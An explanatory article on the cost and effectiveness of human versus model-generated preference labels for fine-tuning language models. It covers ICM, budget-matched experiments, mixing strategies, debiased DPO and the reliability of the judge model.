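People write the task description, pick the claims and define what counts as a contradiction. In announcing *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researchers acknowledged that ICM gives limited control over the model's final behaviour, so it still needs human input such as a written constitution. They propose using ICM within Constitutional AI to label which of two answers better follows a given principle. Someone would then have to check that the model had understood the principle as intended.

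A few human labels can improve ICM's labels as well as check them. Mahbub and colleagues tested this on the three countries whose opinions ICM predicted worst. In each of four runs, the program found the question on which it was least certain, and the researchers fixed that answer to the true one. These four labels raised accuracy for Nigeria by about 33 points to 70%, while four labels on random questions raised it only to 42%. The coherence score fell as accuracy rose, which is direct evidence that the most coherent labels were not the correct ones. The experiment simulated the human answers from survey data and used one set of random seeds, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

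Such a large gain from so few labels suggests that the labels moved the search from one pattern to another. A developer could use a few human labels in the same way for preference pairs. If two runs of the search end with different labels, one set favouring correct answers and the other favouring long ones, people need to judge only pairs on which the sets disagree. If each judgement is right 75% of the time, with independent errors, the majority of 21 judgements will pick the better set more than 99% of the time. At $1 per label, this would cost $21, compared with $5,000 to label every pair in Anthropic's second experiment. The method works only if one of the runs has found the right concept and the annotators do not prefer long answers themselves.

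## What the same money buys: human and synthetic labels compared

For $5,000, a developer can buy human labels on 5,000 pairs, or about half a million pairs whose prompts, answers and labels all come from models. Most comparisons of human and AI labels use the same number of each, so they don't account for this difference in price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gave both kinds the same budget. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where the paper tested both, but adding more of it soon stopped improving the policy.

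### How the experiment works

The researchers trained three pretrained models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on two tasks: giving helpful answers and summarizing Reddit posts. Each model received data worth $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000. These sums buy very little human data, so the researchers added a $13,000 budget for human data alone. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer from each pair, then DPO on the full pairs.

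Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT makes a synthetic conversation by adopting a random persona to write the user's messages, then replying as the assistant. It writes two versions of the last reply. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compares them 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict becomes the label. For the other task, the Llama model invents a Reddit post and summarizes it twice.

The human summarization data came from TL;DR. For helpfulness, the researchers used HelpSteer3, Anthropic's dataset and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b then judged the trained policies' answers to 2,048 test prompts per task against the answers that annotators had preferred in Anthropic's or the TL;DR test data.

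### What one example costs

The human price comes from an earlier Anthropic project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, in which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 38,961 conversations, or about $1.54 each. Banerjee and colleagues counted roughly 45,000 examples in the public release, which gives about $1.33 each. They used $1.30 for every human dataset.

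The synthetic price is based on commercial rates for running the models. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56 and judging them cost $1,052.67, a total of about one cent for each of the 105,128 finished pairs. Summarization pairs cost about two cents each.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarization pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
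| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Almost all of the synthetic cost came from collecting 32 votes per pair. A single vote would have matched the majority 92% of the time for helpfulness and 88% for summaries, and would have cut the price to less than a tenth of a cent. In their theory of how to divide a labelling budget, Dong and colleagues treat AI labels as free, which is nearly true at these prices.

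The price of human labels is much less certain. Ganguli and colleagues paid for whole conversations, in which a worker usually wrote one to four messages and chose between two replies each time, so a single comparison cost less than $1.30. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) probably cost more, because it used three to five annotators per pair, each of whom also wrote a short justification. A typical pair from the general part of the dataset, including the preceding conversation, is about 6,000 characters, or 1,000 words, and takes around four minutes to read. At $15 an hour, that reading costs $1 per annotator, or $3 to $5 per pair, so 10,000 pairs would cost $30,000 to $50,000 instead of $13,000.

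### Early gains and a low ceiling

On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. On summaries, most of the gain came within the first $100, and performance then levelled off or declined slightly.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this ceiling depends on the quality of the data. Every pair comes from the same small generator and the same judge, so each additional pair probably adds less new information. As Olmo declined, the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. A developer can measure this share without labels or a judge. A sharp rise is a reason to run a full evaluation, but a steady share does not show that further training is safe.

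With up to 769 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, all three models stayed close to their starting performance. With 10,000 pairs, Llama and Qwen did better than their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not. Those 10,000 pairs cost 33 to 65 times as much as the $200 to $400 of synthetic data that already gave high win rates. On summaries, human data still gave worse results than synthetic data for all three models. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% at its best with synthetic data.

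A small amount of human data even made Qwen worse at summarizing:

| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The researchers' explanation is that a small training set damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Olmo and Llama began with win rates near zero on this task, so they had little skill to damage.

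Small human budgets were also at a disadvantage because the same few examples had to teach the pretrained model first to answer in the right format and stop, and then to match human preferences. This disadvantage has little to do with the quality of human judgement. With 307 pairs, two passes in batches of 16 give about 38 updates in each stage of training, compared with about 4,900 for 39,200 pairs. It would be more sensible to use cheap model-written answers for supervised fine-tuning and spend the human budget only on comparisons. The experiment does not test this approach, which might make human labels look considerably better at $400 or $1,000.

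### Labels or answers?

The two kinds of data differ in their answers as well as their labels. The summaries in TL;DR date from 2020 or earlier, whereas a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. Since supervised fine-tuning imitates the preferred answers, a policy trained on TL;DR learns to write like the reference summaries it is later compared with. Perfect imitation would give a win rate of about 50%, and any further gain would have to come from DPO. Qwen's 53% and Llama's 59% are not far above that level. With synthetic data, imitation alone can exceed 50%, because the synthetic answers can be better than the reference summaries.

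The results for helpfulness fit this explanation. HelpSteer3, whose answers come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, did best among the human datasets. Anthropic's data from 2022 did less well, even though the test prompts came from the same source. (An appendix says the researchers used this dataset only for testing and as a template, which contradicts the results they report for it.) Wang and colleagues also rate Anthropic's data as low in quality because its answers come from a few relatively weak models and checks on its annotators were limited.

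SHP did worst, and every model trained on it performed worse than before training. Its preferred answers are forum comments, which can earn high scores for being funny or easy to notice. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums and to pairs with a large difference in score did not solve the problem. Before paying extra for human data, developers therefore need to know what people were judging and how they expressed their preferences.

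Comparing the labels alone would require people and a judge model to label the same answers. Lee and colleagues at Google did this in 2023, and policies trained on equal numbers of human and AI labels performed equally well at summarization. If the labels are about equally useful, the cheaper kind gives better results for the same budget, until adding more labels stops helping. That supports the direction of the new result, but the size of the gap is partly due to the age of the human datasets.

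### Why mixing did not help

Human data has a higher ceiling and synthetic data a faster start, so the two seem to complement each other. Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures at $13,000, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data, but synthetic pairs still often outnumbered human ones. For helpfulness, a 95/5 split buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones. The numbers come close only at 99/1, with 9,900 human pairs and 12,700 synthetic ones.

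Mixtures of human and synthetic data almost never beat the better of the two alone. With Llama on summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, below both the 59% for human data and the 72% for synthetic data. For Qwen on helpfulness, single runs of two mixtures scored slightly higher than human data alone, but the averages did not.

Pooling treats every pair as equally reliable. At the 95/5 split, the judge labelled 87% of the helpfulness pairs, so the human labels can do little to counter a bias in the judge's preferences. Debiased DPO instead uses the human labels to measure that bias, and Xia and colleagues found that it beat pooling. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage for image generators. With equal numbers of human and synthetic labels, an automatic scorer rated the debiased model's images above the pooled model's in 64% of comparisons for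 one generator and 61% for another.

So the failure of simple mixtures isn't evidence against correction, but correction might not have made these mixtures work either, because correcting a label doesn't improve the old summary that the model learns to imitate.

Human labels can also guide an AI judge instead of being mixed with its labels in the training set. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares several ways of relabelling a human-verified set of pairs. Models alone matched the verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar verified examples in the prompt, they matched 93% and 84%. People without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. The comparison favours methods that use AI, because the annotators who produced the verified labels could consult search engines and language models. Ai2's *Hybrid Preferences* uses a learned routing rule to send only selected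 pairs to people.

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, did find a benefit from plain mixing, although they studied fact-checking and question answering, not preferences. When they held the number of examples fixed, replacing up to 90% of the human data with synthetic data usually did little harm, but replacing the last 10% did a lot. Including just 125 human examples in a training set of 5,000 reliably gave better results than using synthetic data alone. The test examples were human-written and came from the same datasets as the human training data, so the human data closely matched the test.

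Ashok and May estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the gain from 200 human ones. The median was about 17,000 for WANLI, a dataset on whether one statement follows from another, so human examples are the better buy for WANLI if each costs less than about 85 synthetic ones. The break-even ratio is about 185 for FairyTaleQA, 30 for ROPES and 1 for FEVER. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices for helpfulness data, a human example costs nearly 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so human examples would be worth buying for only one of these four datasets, FairyTaleQA. Ashok and May warn against taking such extrapolations literally.

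### What price would reverse the result?

Banerjee and colleagues checked their conclusions at human labelling prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per example and found that they held. Across that range, the cost of 10,000 pairs varies only from $10,000 to $16,000.

Human labels would have to be much cheaper to reverse this outcome. For Llama and Qwen on helpfulness, 10,000 human pairs were enough to beat the best synthetic result. For that many pairs to cost $400, each would have to cost 4 cents. At $15 an hour, that pays for about 10 seconds of work, the least time that any pair took Skywork's annotators. The required price could be higher, because fewer pairs might have been enough and the experiment included no HelpSteer3 budgets between 769 and 10,000 pairs. If 3,000 pairs were enough, each could cost 13 cents.

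Published prices suggest that this figure is low but not impossible. Skywork's verified pairs cost between 10 and 70 cents each. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, human labels cost about 8 cents each and GPT-5.2 labels about 0.1 cents. The annotators only had to classify comments, which is much quicker than comparing two long answers. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), which examines how to divide money between supervised fine-tuning and preference data, cites 50 cents to $1 for a human example and 0.1 to 1 cent for one from a model.

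At the dataset sizes tested, even 10,000 free human pairs would have given a worse policy than synthetic labels for Olmo on helpfulness and for all three models on summaries. Larger human datasets might still match them.

The better choice also depends on the budget. A developer spending $13,000 on a helpful version of Llama or Qwen would already do better with human data, provided that results from synthetic data do not start improving again beyond $1,000. Commercial budgets are far larger. The $500,000 contract that Lambert describes as small would buy about 385,000 pairs at $1.30 each, and this experiment cannot show which source would give better results at that scale. Lambert adds that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known.

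### How far to trust the judge

All of these win rates depend on gpt-oss-20b as the judge. To check its judgments, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other on 80% and with the judge on 72% and 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other on only 60%, and with the judge on 78% and 66%. With 50 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 6 or 7 percentage points. The check would reveal a nearly useless judge, but it could easily miss a moderate bias towards one kind of training data.

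A second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the same verdict as the first on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summary comparisons. Each task had 2,048 comparisons for each of five models. The larger sample makes these figures more precise, but two judge models can share a bias.

A more specific problem with the summarization test is that the synthetic labels and the final evaluation shared much of the same standard. The judge labelled the synthetic pairs under instructions to weigh coverage, accuracy and coherence, and to give less weight to polished sentences. The final evaluation instructions used nearly the same wording and added strict rules on length and format. OpenAI's contractors had labelled TL;DR years earlier under other instructions. This difference could account for part of the synthetic data's lead on summaries. It matters less for helpfulness, where both sets of instructions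 are short and general.

A preference for long answers is unlikely to explain the helpfulness results, because policies trained on synthetic data averaged 82 tokens per answer, compared with 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3. At small budgets, the helpfulness gap between the two sources is also very large, and both training runs gave the same order, so the advantage of synthetic data at those budgets is probably real even if the exact win rates are unreliable.

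### The human work inside the models

A synthetic pair costs one cent only because other people have already paid for the models that produce it. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of the Llama and Qwen models used human feedback to train them. The researchers also used human datasets directly. They gave the generator a sample conversation from Anthropic's data as a guide to style and length, and filtered its output to match the lengths in the human data.

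A single developer can reasonably leave this earlier work out of the price, because the models are free to download and the work is already done. But the one-cent price covers only preferences that the judge has learned. A developer who wants to teach a new policy on medical advice, or the tastes of a group that the judge predicts poorly, can't get those preferences by collecting more votes from the same judge.

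The human price is incomplete too, because it covers only the crowdworkers' pay. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering, model training and inference raised the total cost of their dataset at least tenfold. Synthetic data also needs engineers, and Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline lost about half of its raw conversations and posts in cleaning. Their experiments used about 9,650 hours of GPU time. At $1.75 an hour, the rental price that *Balancing the Budget* gives for a different GPU, that time would cost nearly $17,000, more than the largest labelling budget they compared. They spent most of the hours repeating the training across models, datasets and budgets, so a developer who trains one policy would pay far less.
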